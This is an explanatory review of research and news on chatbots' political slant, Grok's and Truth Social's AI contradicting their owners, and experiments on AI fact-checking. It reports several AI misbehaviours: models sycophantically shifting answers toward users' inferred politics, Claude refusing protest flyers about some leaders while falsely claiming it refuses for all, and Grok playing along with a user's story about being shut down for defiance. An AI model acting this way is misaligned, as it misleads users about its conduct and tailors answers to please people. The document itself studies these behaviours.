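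Google's and DeepSeek's models were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. This is hard to reconcile with Democrats seeing a slant in seven companies' models, since those seven must include Google, DeepSeek or both. The researchers may have pooled the answers differently for the two results.

Asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers judged the answer left-leaning. They may have been reacting to the conclusion, the missing arguments or both.

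### Instructions to be neutral

The researchers also told models to be neutral and asked people to judge the new answers. On the death penalty, a Google model now gave strong arguments for both sides and wrote that there was "no widespread consensus on this issue". The neutral answers more often included words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". Readers considered these answers less biased and better, trusted them more and were more willing to consider using the model. According to Polarization Research Lab, which Westwood directs, the instruction reduced perceived slant particularly among Republicans.

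Since the researchers changed only the instruction, the comparison shows that a company can affect perceived neutrality without retraining its model. What readers liked about the new answers is less clear. Some may have responded more to words that signal balance, such as "complex", than to the arguments. Hall also warns that a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo, which some users would consider a slant.

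In Free Systems, Hall reports a second round of results, for major models released by late summer 2025. Readers scored every model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and they now scored Grok as the most left-leaning. Grok had made headlines that July for calling itself "MechaHitler", so its public reputation was very different from readers' judgements of its anonymous answers. Unlike the study's participants, the mostly Republican users who consult Grok on X know which model is answering and who owns it.

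Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that readers had scored as unslanted than to answers that favoured their own side. Hall concludes that Americans don't want a chatbot to echo their politics. But these ratings are weaker evidence than the effect of the neutrality instruction, because a reader who likes an answer may call it both good and unslanted.

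### Tests without public raters

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) describes a June 2026 test in which the Washington Post asked six newer models questions from the Westwood study and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The newspaper also asked each model every question five times and found that the share of answers in each category stayed fairly stable.

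The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results by model. The table compares these results with how readers perceived older models from the same companies.

| Company | Readers' perception, 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strongest left slant | 80% |
| DeepSeek | Indistinguishable from neutral | 70% |
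| Anthropic | Some left slant | 43% |
| xAI | Second-strongest left slant | 40% |
| Google | Indistinguishable from neutral | 7% |

The two methods agree about OpenAI and Google but not about DeepSeek. Readers may have missed a lean in DeepSeek's answers, or its newer model may lean more than the old one. The sixth model was Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, which advertises its "conservative principles". Half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including on trans rights, where its position matched Musk's. A model can therefore lean left overall and still lean right on a topic its owner cares about.

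The 30-word limit probably exaggerated the one-sidedness, because it left little room for two positions and the reasons for each. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had used the same instructions but allowed longer answers. Anthropic told the newspaper that the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude, which generally has more space for context. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings.

A critic reran the test on GPT-5.5 and got a result similar to the newspaper's 80%. Without the word limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%, and without any of the formatting instructions it fell to 34%. The share fell to 16% when the critic also removed questions on which one side's supposed position is unpopular even with that side, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. But when the critic also counted answers that mentioned both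 sides and preferred one, 73% of answers to the remaining questions leaned left to some degree. The newspaper's test seems to have overstated how often the model ignores conservative arguments, but to have been right that it leans left.

The Decoder makes a different criticism, that sorting answers into left and right may be too simple. Some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model that gave them equal space would distort the facts. Gemini's balance has this drawback, as it was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, saying that expansion could strengthen the American economy.

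Other tests also find a left lean. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compared six models' answers to 1,540 survey questions with those of Democrats and Republicans. Each model's answers were closer to Democrats' on 57% to 63% of all the questions and on 75% to 82% of the 293 that divided the parties most. Public ratings are less uniform. Stray and colleagues found that liberals approved of default responses more than conservatives did for every model except Grok.

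The same audit found that the models' answers shifted right when the person asking seemed to be a conservative Republican, and the models that leaned furthest left shifted the most. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested answers that models gave without any information about the user's politics. A conservative who has revealed their views to a chatbot may therefore see less of a left slant than the study's participants did.

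### How much does the hostile media effect explain?

Some of the slant that users perceive might come from the users themselves rather than from the answers, through the hostile media effect. In a well-known experiment published in 1985, the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television reports about a massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the reports were biased against its side. One explanation is that committed people compare coverage with what they believe is true, so a balanced report seems to give the other side too much credit. Another is that they notice and remember the hostile passages more than the friendly ones.

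This effect alone would lead Democrats to see a Republican slant in the same answers that Republicans see as slanted toward Democrats. But Democrats also perceived most companies' models as slanted toward Democrats, so Hall argues in Free Systems that partisanship doesn't entirely drive perceptions of slant. The researchers also doubt that readers mistook unwelcome facts for bias, because most of the study's questions were about values.

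The effect probably does explain some of the results. In the late summer round, Republicans saw more left slant than Democrats did in each of the five major models, and Democrats saw a left slant in only three. The two influences can be separated by treating each party's score as a shared perception with a partisan shift in opposite directions:

*Republican score = shared perception − shift*

*Democratic score = shared perception + shift*

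As an invented example, suppose Republicans score a model at −0.20 and Democrats score it at −0.06. The shared perception is the average of the two, −0.13, and the shift is half the difference, 0.07. If Democrats instead gave +0.20, the shared perception would be zero, and the hostile media effect could account for both scores. When both parties' scores are negative, the shared perception is larger in size than the shift, as it was for three of the five models in the real results. For the other two, the hostile media effect could explain most or even all of the slant that Republicans saw.

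Readers must have been responding to differences in the text, not just to a shared prejudice about chatbots. Politicians have campaigned against "woke AI", and members of both parties may now expect any chatbot to lean left. But participants didn't know which model wrote which answer, so this expectation can't explain why o3 scored −0.17 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only −0.02. It also can't easily explain why the neutrality instruction reduced the perceived slant.

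The experiments by He and colleagues also suggest that perceptions loosely follow a chatbot's actual lean. Participants reported greater political distance from a chatbot on the opposing side than from one on their own (Cliff's delta = 0.29). In random pairs with one participant from each group, the participant with the opposing chatbot would report the greater distance 29 percentage points more often than the other would. But the deliberate lean and the source labels made these chatbots' slant easier to recognise than an ordinary chatbot's.

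The claim that readers weren't reacting to facts is less secure, because questions about tariffs and Russia involve facts as well as values. Hall and his colleagues planned to test questions on which the facts are clear. Hall suggested in Harrison's article that people might see bias even in the tone of "I'll just tell you facts".

Party membership is also a rough measure of commitment. The hostile media effect concerns people with strong views on an issue, and many Democrats and Republicans have no strong view on, say, school vouchers. A better test would recruit committed people on both sides of one issue and show them an answer that uncommitted people consider balanced. The opinion polls can't substitute for such a test because equal distrust of chatbots among Democrats and Republicans could come from either the hostile media effect or a shared belief that chatbots make things up.

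### Bias that isn't left or right

An answer can treat Democrats and Republicans fairly and still assume a particular kind of reader. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor whom Schaul interviewed, says the data behind AI models tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic people. Studies that ask Americans whether an answer leans toward either party would not detect this tendency.

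In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about asking chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Many participants described chatbots as unbiased, neutral or objective, often in contrast to the people around them. One lesbian participant from a rural, religious area wanted to ask about identifying as non-binary and preferred an "unbiased, non-judging chatbot" to a person who might be prejudiced. Few participants gave social bias as a reason to avoid chatbots. Those who complained of bias usually meant sycophancy, and one found chatbots "too pro-me".

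Other participants said that chatbots gave generic advice or couldn't understand their circumstances. Hobbs and colleagues infer that these users see supposedly neutral answers as written for a default user, often a white, heterosexual, cisgender man from the West. They connect this to the "god trick", feminist scholar Donna Haraway's 1988 phrase for presenting a particular person's view as a view from nowhere.

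This goes further than what the participants wrote. They called the advice generic, but in the comments that Hobbs and colleagues quote, they don't say whom it would suit better, and a straight user might find the same advice just as generic. In the survey, only 33% of the 21 transgender participants felt positive about chatbots, compared with 73% of other LGBTQ+ participants. But that sample is small, and people who disliked chatbots also mentioned privacy, the environment and harm to their own thinking.

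A user can see a chatbot as unbiased and still find its advice too generic, as the participant from the rural area did. For someone who expects prejudice from neighbours, generic advice may still be the most neutral advice available.

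## How do audiences read a chatbot that contradicts a prominent person?

People who see a chatbot publicly contradict a famous person usually know who owns the chatbot, and sometimes the owner is that person. Grok has repeatedly criticised Elon Musk, and the search tool on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, has disputed many of Trump's claims. People have taken such replies as proof that the chatbot is independent or that the mainstream media has captured it, as a malfunction, or as a joke. Their interpretation probably depends heavily on what they already believed about the chatbot and its owner.

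### How a reply reaches an audience

When an X user tags Grok beneath a post, the reply appears in the same thread, where the person who made the disputed claim and everyone else can read it. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined a random sample of 169,137 of these exchanges from the feature's first three months. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads. Users typically tagged Grok about five hours after a thread began, and it typically answered in under three minutes.

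About 38% of the exchanges touched on politics. Users asked Grok to verify a claim in 17.8% of requests, and to challenge a view or supply arguments for one in another 12.5%. These shares are rough because another language model sorted the requests, and its labels didn't always match those of human checkers.

Few people see a typical contradiction on X. The median reply had 44 impressions (appearances on a screen) and no likes, reposts or answers.

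The famous contradictions spread because people shared them outside the original thread or chat. In November 2024, before the tagging feature existed, user Gary Koepnick shared an answer in which Grok called Musk a major spreader of misinformation. The post drew almost 7 million views, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Own AI Grok Accuses Him Of Spreading ‘Election-Related Misinformation’*. That is about 160,000 times the median reach of Grok's own replies.

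Users can also overstate a chatbot's answer when they share it. During the dispute over Gavin Newsom's photographs of sleeping soldiers, one user wrote "You're sharing fake photos" and attached a screenshot of Grok's answer. According to Al Jazeera, that answer was only that a reverse image search could not find the exact source.

The public sees an unrepresentative sample of what Grok writes about its owner, Elon Musk. An answer becomes news only if a user asks the question, someone shares the answer and a journalist finds it interesting, and all of these people are likely to favour surprises. Grok criticising Musk is therefore more likely to be reported than Grok agreeing with him.

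Indicator, a publication about digital deception, runs a public tracker that depends less on what journalists find amusing. It lists the posts that drew the most English-language fact-checking requests to Grok, with the number of requests, the median reply and any Community Notes. Mantzarlis, who introduced the tracker, considers a large number of requests a good sign that a post contains viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim, regardless of Grok's answer. The tracker shows which claims people question, but it can't show how they interpret the answers.

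Renault and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans. A neutral checker would therefore contradict Republicans more often even if both parties' posts were equally accurate. Grok and Perplexity also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, which widens the gap. A Republican who reads these threads every day could easily conclude that Grok is hostile.

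### Grok and Elon Musk

*Even Musk’s Grok knows* (Musto, 2024) reports that when Koepnick asked Grok who personally spreads the most misinformation on X, Grok called Musk "one of the most significant spreaders of misinformation on X" since he bought the platform. It pointed to Musk's reach and the content of his posts, and attributed the judgement to "various analyses, social media sentiment, and reports". Anyone who distrusts those sources could dismiss the answer.

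In January 2025, users found that Grok answered "no" when asked for a yes-or-no answer to whether Musk was a good person. Morris (2025), in *Is Elon Musk a good person?*, asked it to explain. Grok listed allegations about working conditions at Tesla, Musk's settlement of securities fraud charges and his posts about COVID-19. It also credited him with contributions to innovation and added that whether he is "bad" is subjective. The original answer was blunt partly because the question left no room for that qualification. The answer was also a value judgment, so it couldn't show that Musk had got any fact wrong.

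Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Finds Over Half of His Tweets ‘False’* reports that Isaac Saul, founder of the nonpartisan news outlet Tangle, asked Grok to assess the last 1,000 posts by its owner, Elon Musk, and that Grok rated more than half "false or misleading". A language model can produce a tally like this without counting anything, so the figure is weak evidence about Musk's accuracy unless someone checks the posts.

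Grok's answers about Musk were also unstable. TheWrap's *Grok Walks Back Talk That Elon Musk Is No. 1 Misinformation Spreader* reports that in early 2025 Linus Ekenstam, an AI expert, asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X. Grok replied "Elon Musk", and TheWrap got the same result that Sunday. By Monday, Grok no longer gave a direct answer. xAI had also interfered with such answers. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, covered the company's explanation for one such change.

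According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Has a Problem*, by May 2025 Grok had annoyed some of Musk's allies among Trump supporters by contradicting the administration on tariffs, the arrest of a federal judge and the alleged gang ties of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a man the government had wrongly deported. On May 1, a user asked Grok why MAGA, Trump's movement, liked its answers less "the smarter you get". In a post that went viral, Grok replied that xAI had "tried to train me to appeal to the right" but that its focus on truth could frustrate people who expected agreement.

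Grok described itself differently as users pressed it. Fox 5 NY's *AI bot Grok suggests facts ‘clash with some MAGA expectations’* (2025) quotes the rest of the exchange. When a user asked whether xAI was trying to make it a conservative propagandist, Grok denied this and said the company aimed for neutrality. When another user raised the earlier remark, it replied that its answers "often lean left on issues like transgender rights or economics". Readers who wanted to call Grok brave, neutral or left-wing could each find a supporting quotation in the thread. These statements are not good evidence of how Grok was trained, because a model has no reliable record of its training.

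Landymore (2026), in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, reports that in November 2026 Musk asked Grok about a meme that downplayed the Atlantic slave trade. Grok called the meme's claims "mostly accurate". When another user asked whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account, Grok answered "Yes", quoted the account's posts praising Nazis and added that Musk had replied to and reposted the account several times before.

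The two answers together are more informative than the headline. A chatbot under Musk's control would be unlikely to give the reply about the account, and one hostile to him would be unlikely to support the meme he had asked about. An independent chatbot might give both answers, but so might a sycophantic one, because each answer was roughly what the question invited.

### Truth Social's search tool and Donald Trump

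Truth Social launched Truth Search AI in August 2025, using technology from the search company Perplexity. Trump holds a majority stake in the platform's owner, Trump Media & Technology Group. Harwell tested the tool for the Washington Post in *New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* (2025). The chatbot answered that tariffs are a tax on Americans and that the 2020 election was not stolen. It called January 6 a violent "insurrection" and linked it to Trump's "baseless claims" of fraud.

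Some answers disputed claims Trump had just posted on the same platform. He had written that crime in Washington was "totally out of control", but the tool cited substantial declines in violent crime through 2024. It also answered that "the evidence does not support" his claim that tariffs were greatly helping the stock market. But it agreed with him that AI is one of history's most important technological revolutions.

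The tool gave these answers while citing mostly Trump-friendly outlets. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* compared the tool's answers to seven questions with those from Perplexity's public website. The questions included why the House of Representatives had impeached Trump and whether he had lost the 2020 election. Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, for every answer on Truth Social. The other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. The public version cited Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico, among others. The two versions had no sources in common, but their answers were generally similar.

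One explanation is that a tool limited to friendly outlets can still find facts that are awkward for Trump, because Fox News also reports court rulings and election results. When Harwell asked who the best president was, the tool cited a Fox News article to support its statement that Barack Obama had the highest favourability among living presidents. Another explanation is that the model may take much of an answer from its training and use the search results mainly for links. Axios' comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that controlling a chatbot's sources gives its owner only limited control over its conclusions.

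Three months later, the tool was still contradicting Trump. The Independent's *Trump’s own Truth Social AI tool is calling BS on his claims* reports that The Bulwark, a political news site, asked it five questions to test its impartiality. It answered that American businesses and consumers mainly bear the cost of tariffs, although Trump had said tariffs "cost Americans nothing". It also disputed his statements about the 2020 election, January 6, grocery prices and ending foreign wars.

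Five questions on disputed claims by Trump are a weak test of impartiality, because a tool biased against him would pass as easily as an impartial one. A better test would include claims on which Trump is right and his opponents are wrong.

### Independence, capture, malfunction or joke

Journalists have often described these replies as acts of independence. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk’s AI turns on him*, wrote that Grok had "seemingly gone into business for itself". Some users went further and treated the chatbot as a threatened whistleblower. One warned Grok that Musk "might turn you off", according to Mediaite's *Grok Reveals Elon Musk Has Tried Tweaking My Responses*. Grok answered that this would "spark a big debate on AI freedom vs. corporate power", continuing the user's story about a defiant machine. Sceptical readers objected to such exchanges because a language model tends to produce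 the kind of answer that a question leads toward.

Musk has read some contradictions as signs that the chatbot is under someone else's influence instead of its owner's, as when he blamed the "legacy media" for Grok's answer on political violence. This reading is hard to disprove because most chatbots do learn from and cite mainstream news. It is less convincing for Truth Search AI, which links to Fox News, though a determined critic could still blame the underlying model. David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, told Harwell, "Their own AI is now being too 'woke' for them." He meant this as a comment on Trump's allies, since he thought the answers showed how hard it is to change an established record.

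Trump Media's spokeswoman, Shannon Devine, called the Washington Post's reporters "irrelevant partisan hacks", but the company did not accuse its tool of anything. By attacking the people who had publicised the contradiction, the company could avoid saying whether the tool's answers were correct. The White House declined to comment.

Companies have a reason to call an embarrassing answer a malfunction, because they can then change it without seeming to censor it. In February 2025, users asked Grok 3 who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and it listed Trump first. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's own AI chatbot, Grok 3, rebels against its right-wing creators* reports that an xAI employee confirmed the behaviour and that the company added an instruction not to comment on such cases. The team called it a "really terrible and bad failure from Grok". The headline presents the answer as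 rebellion, while the engineers treated it as a fault. The engineers had the better case, because a chatbot that says who deserves execution is faulty whether it names its owner's allies or their opponents.

Many people found the contradictions funny. Gizmodo called the exchanges "genuinely hilarious", and Landymore's article includes the line "Maximum narc-seeking AI", a play on Musk's promise of a "maximum truth-seeking" one. xAI had encouraged this by advertising Grok as rebellious and humorous. Bobek and colleagues classed about one request in ten as humour. A person who shares a screenshot because it is funny may not believe the answer or think the chatbot impartial, so the 7 million views of Koepnick's post don't measure Grok's authority.

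All these reactions come from people who chose to speak or whom a journalist chose to quote, so they show a range of readings but not how common each one is.

### Why a statement against interest persuades

A statement against interest harms the speaker or the speaker's owner. People tend to believe such statements because the most obvious motive for lying is missing. A car dealer who praises a car may want to sell it, but if the dealer warns a customer about the gearbox, the gearbox is probably bad. American courts use similar reasoning when they admit some second-hand statements that would have exposed the original speaker to punishment or financial loss.

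Even a disreputable speaker can be persuasive when he argues against his own interest. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read arguments attributed to a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker law enforcement, which would have benefited him, but persuasive when he argued for stronger enforcement.

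The reasoning applies less neatly to a chatbot. The dealer loses a sale, but criticism from Grok harms its owner, Musk, rather than Grok itself. The inference therefore depends on Musk's control over Grok. An onlooker thinks that Musk could have prevented the answer and didn't, and concludes that he doesn't restrict Grok's answers. But Musk may have tried to prevent it and failed, in which case the answer shows only that the model is hard to control.

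An occasional insult to Musk may not hurt xAI, because it supports the company's claim that Grok is a truth-seeking chatbot. Gizmodo similarly thought that xAI probably appreciated Grok's assurances of neutrality while the company was trying to raise $20 billion.

A simple calculation shows how far one contradiction should change someone's mind. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose an onlooker considers three hypotheses equally likely: the owner controls the chatbot, the chatbot is independent, or it is hostile to its owner. The onlooker thinks that a controlled chatbot would contradict its owner 10% of the time on a question like this, an independent one 60% of the time and a hostile one 90% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the new probability of each hypothesis:

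*probability after = (probability before × chance of a contradiction) / sum of these products for all hypotheses*

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of a contradiction | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled by its owner | 33.3% | 10% | 3.3% | 6% |
| Independent | 33.3% | 60% | 20% | 38% |
| Hostile to its owner | 33.3% | 90% | 30% | 56% |

The products add up to 53.3%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. One reply nearly rules out control, lowering its probability from 33% to 6%. But the probability of hostility rises more than that of independence, because a hostile chatbot would be even more likely to contradict its owner. An onlooker therefore has good reason to stop calling the chatbot a mouthpiece, but doesn't yet have good reason to call it fair.

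People with different starting beliefs can draw opposite conclusions from the same reply. Suppose a critic of Musk starts at 80% for control, 15% for independence and 5% for hostility. After Grok contradicts Musk once, the critic is at about 37%, 42% and 21%. A Musk supporter who already suspects "woke" AI might start at 5%, 15% and 80%, and end at about 1%, 11% and 88%. The same contradiction raises the critic's belief in Grok's independence and lowers the supporter's. Both have reasoned correctly from their starting beliefs, without distorting the evidence.

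After one contradiction, agreeing with the owner can make a chatbot look more independent than contradicting the owner again. Under the same assumptions, a controlled chatbot agrees with its owner 90% of the time, an independent one 40% and a hostile one 10%. If an onlooker starts out considering all three equally likely and then sees one contradiction and one agreement, the probability that the chatbot is independent rises to 57%, while the probabilities of control and hostility fall to about 21% each. Grok's two answers from November 2026 also include one contradiction and one agreement, but the calculation leaves out the possibility that Grok was agreeing with each questioner.

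It also assumes that the onlooker has seen a typical reply. Someone who reads about a contradiction in the news has usually seen one that other people selected. Suppose 50 users put a question about the owner to the controlled chatbot, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting a contradiction. The chance that at least one of them gets one is:

*1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%*

That user will probably post the answer, and the other 49 will have nothing remarkable to share. A contradiction would almost certainly appear in public under all three hypotheses, so an onlooker learns very little from seeing one. The true figure is lower because answers to the same question are not independent, but news of a single contradiction is still much weaker evidence than it seems. The tests of Truth Search AI are stronger evidence because the reporters chose their own questions and reported agreements too.

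### Which leaders do chatbots criticise?

In July 2026, Euronews reported that chatbots are less willing to criticise authoritarian leaders than Western ones (*AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones*, 2026). This difference suggests that chatbots are not independent judges of powerful people. The report was based on *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta. The Board asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions.

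On average, the models refused 14% of requests about places where people can freely criticise the authorities and 34% of requests about places that enforce laws against such criticism. In a statistical model, the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

The researchers compared countries with permissive speech laws to countries with restrictive ones. The permissive group included Chile, Japan and Taiwan along with the United Kingdom and the United States, so "Western" is a poor description of the comparison. The restrictive group was Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. Refusals were unusually common for Taiwan, which has strong protections for free speech.

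The models also didn't generally favor authoritarian governments. When the researchers asked for a yes or no, the models were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones. They were more likely to advise against joining protests in restrictive places, but 57% of those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. Much of this advice seems to be about the protester's safety.

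The study still weakens the idea that a chatbot that criticises Trump must be an independent judge. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers against Trump and King Charles in all five attempts for each. It refused all five times for each of Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's Mohammed bin Salman and the king of Thailand. In some of these refusals, Claude claimed that it wouldn't write such material about any political leader. A user who asked about only one leader wouldn't see the difference, and might conclude from a refusal about Xi that Claude applied the same rule to everyone, or from a flyer against Trump that it was fearless.

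The Oversight Board couldn't determine whether training data, later tuning or deliberate company policy caused the pattern. It also tested the underlying models, with an instruction to follow requests exactly, rather than the chatbots people normally use. Writing a flyer on request is different from judging whether a leader's claim is true, so the results can't show that a chatbot would hesitate to correct a false statement by Xi.

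Grok is an exception to the main finding. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for flyers and limericks, whichever leader they were about, which supports its reputation for saying what other chatbots won't. But when the researchers asked for its opinions, it gave unfavourable answers about nearly everyone. Its answers were favourable 2% of the time for China, 2% for Chile and 0% for Turkey, but 49% for Taiwan. A chatbot that usually answers such questions negatively will often also criticise its owner's political allies, and a user who sees only that criticism may mistake a general tendency for an independent judgement.

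## Do people believe the chatbot when it corrects a politician or a partisan claim?

In experiments, people mostly believe the chatbot. When it calls a political claim false, people on both sides tend to trust the claim less, including many who think the chatbot favors the other side. The effect on what they like and share is much smaller, and party loyalty matters more when people know the chatbot is Grok. Researchers have rarely tested what happens when a famous chatbot contradicts a famous politician, the situation that makes headlines.

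### Republicans and Trump's false statements

Hegemann's *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation* came fairly close to testing this. Hegemann recruited 1,450 Republicans in September 2025 and showed each one 17 posts in a simulated Facebook feed, in which invented users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump. Twelve of the statements were misleading and five were true. Each misleading post had an equal chance of carrying no label or a label from AI, independent fact-checkers or other users, with the last imitating X's Community Notes.

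Participants liked, shared or commented on 57.5% of the misleading posts that had no label. A label of any kind lowered this by 1.8 percentage points. The table shows the change for each label, in percentage points. The main analysis leaves out 241 people who didn't engage with any post, and the weighted analysis adjusts the sample to resemble Republicans nationally.

| Label | Main analysis | Everyone included | Weighted |
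|---|---|---|---|
| AI | −2.3 | −2.8 | −2.5 |
| Other users | −2.1 | −2.7 | −1.8 |
| Independent fact-checkers | −1.0 (not significant) | −1.5 | −0.9 (not significant) |

AI labels outperformed fact-checkers' labels by 1.3 points in the main analysis and by about the same amount in the other two. Hegemann had predicted that AI labels would do worst, partly because a 2020 experiment had found that they made Republicans more likely to share false information. Labels from "other users" outperformed fact-checkers' labels by a statistically significant margin only in the main analysis. Fact-checkers' labels may still have had a small effect, since their estimate was negative in all three analyses and significant in one.

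These effects are small. Out of 1,000 views of misleading posts, 552 would lead to engagement with an AI label, compared with 575 without one. The experiment also measured engagement rather than belief. A participant might still believe a labelled post but be too embarrassed to share it. Comments counted as engagement, so someone who wrote that Trump was wrong would have counted the same as someone who applauded.

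The labels helped participants distinguish true statements from false ones. Without labels, participants engaged with true posts 1.5 points more often than with misleading ones, and with labels the gap grew to 4.4 points. Engagement with true posts did not fall, so the labels did not just make people wary of everything.

Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, suggests that AI did better than fact-checkers because Republicans may perceive it as less biased. That is plausible, because 70% of Republicans said in 2019 that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. But she didn't ask participants how biased they thought each source was. The label also said only "AI", so participants had no company or owner to object to.

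### Do partisans give AI a fairer hearing?

In an experiment by Myojung Chung and colleagues, summarised by the Institute for Public Relations, 645 Americans saw a social media post containing misinformation about Democrats or Republicans, followed by a correction. Partisans found the correction less credible when it cleared the other party of a false charge. This difference was smaller when the correction came from AI or a crowd than when it came from human experts.

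Human experts were still the most trusted source overall. Readers may therefore trust an AI checker less than an expert, but with a smaller gap between the parties. This fits the earlier finding that readers can see a machine as less biased without finding it more believable. It isn't obvious which is better for correcting a partisan claim, because an expert might persuade more people in total but fewer of those who least want to hear the correction.

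Fact-checks still seem to work when people know that AI helped make them. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 participants and described some fact-checks as human-made and others as AI-assisted. The fact-checks described as AI-assisted still helped people tell true claims from false ones.

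Other research disagrees with Hegemann about conservatives. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments by Guohou Shan, Sunil Wattal and Jason Thatcher, with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about equally to both and relied more on the reputation of the news source. Thatcher thinks conservatives trust humans as familiar and predictable, while progressives perhaps trust the technology.

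The two results may be more compatible than they seem. Shan and colleagues measured belief, using current news in 2020 and 2022, when few people had used a modern chatbot. Hegemann measured engagement in 2025. Shan and colleagues also had only 370 people, split between two countries and two political camps, so they could have missed an advantage for AI among conservatives, especially one as small as Hegemann's 1.3 points.

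Prior beliefs can make AI corrections less effective on the left as well. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) gave participants a false claim that falling gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to a 50-year low. An automated fact-checker then pointed out that gun ownership hadn't changed. The claim suited supporters of gun control, and the more a participant's prior views favoured it, the more they still believed it after the correction. Those views also affected their opinion of the fact-checker.

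In a second study, the researchers told some participants that the fact-checker was 67% accurate, close to what people expected of such systems, and told others it was 97% accurate. Prior beliefs had less influence in the 97% group. This suggests that doubts about accuracy give partisans a reason, or an excuse, to dismiss an unwelcome correction. But users of Grok or ChatGPT can't look up a single reliable accuracy rate for political claims.

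### Chatbots that lean left or right

An early experiment found no overall benefit from a chatbot's fact-checks. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines and told some of them what ChatGPT 3.5 thought of each one. The researchers measured discernment, which for belief is:

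*discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed*

Fact-checks written by humans raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

ChatGPT's verdicts explain much of the difference. It rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but of the 20 true ones it confirmed only three, called four false and was unsure about the rest. The human fact-checks had worked mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed. When it wrongly called true headlines false, belief in them fell by 13 points, so participants weren't ignoring it.

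He and colleagues used a newer model, GPT 5.1, with live web search and recent headlines. Their participants could question the chatbot, whereas DeVerna and colleagues had shown a fixed answer. In Study 1, 412 people rated their trust in eight headlines, checked four with a left-leaning chatbot and four with a right-leaning one, and then rated the headlines again. In Study 2, another 293 people chose one of the two chatbots and used it for all eight headlines. The table gives the average change in trust on a five-point scale.

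| Headline and verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, correctly called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, correctly called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Everyone in both studies used a chatbot before rating the headlines again, so some of the change may have occurred because participants felt the researchers expected a new answer. This can't explain all of the change, because wrong verdicts moved trust in the wrong direction.

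Uncertain answers had different effects in the two sets of experiments. Belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsure answers, while trust in them fell when the chatbots in He and colleagues' experiments answered "Unverifiable". The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT's unsure answers often began with phrases like "It is possible that", which a reader could take as partial support, whereas "Unverifiable" sounds more like a warning.

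The chatbots' politics made surprisingly little difference. For false headlines, trust fell by about the same amount whether or not participants thought the chatbot shared their politics. For true headlines, trust rose slightly more when the chatbot shared their politics, but the difference was negligible (Cliff's delta = 0.11, where 0 means the two groups' results overlap completely and 1 means they don't overlap at all).

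Perceived political distance mattered mainly when a chatbot confirmed a true headline that favoured the other side. In Study 1, He and colleagues estimated how the gain in trust changed with two distances on a seven-point political scale, one between the participant and the chatbot and the other between the participant and the headline. If they entered both distances as measured, each extra point of distance from the chatbot changed the gain by:

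*0.099 − 0.051 × distance from the headline*

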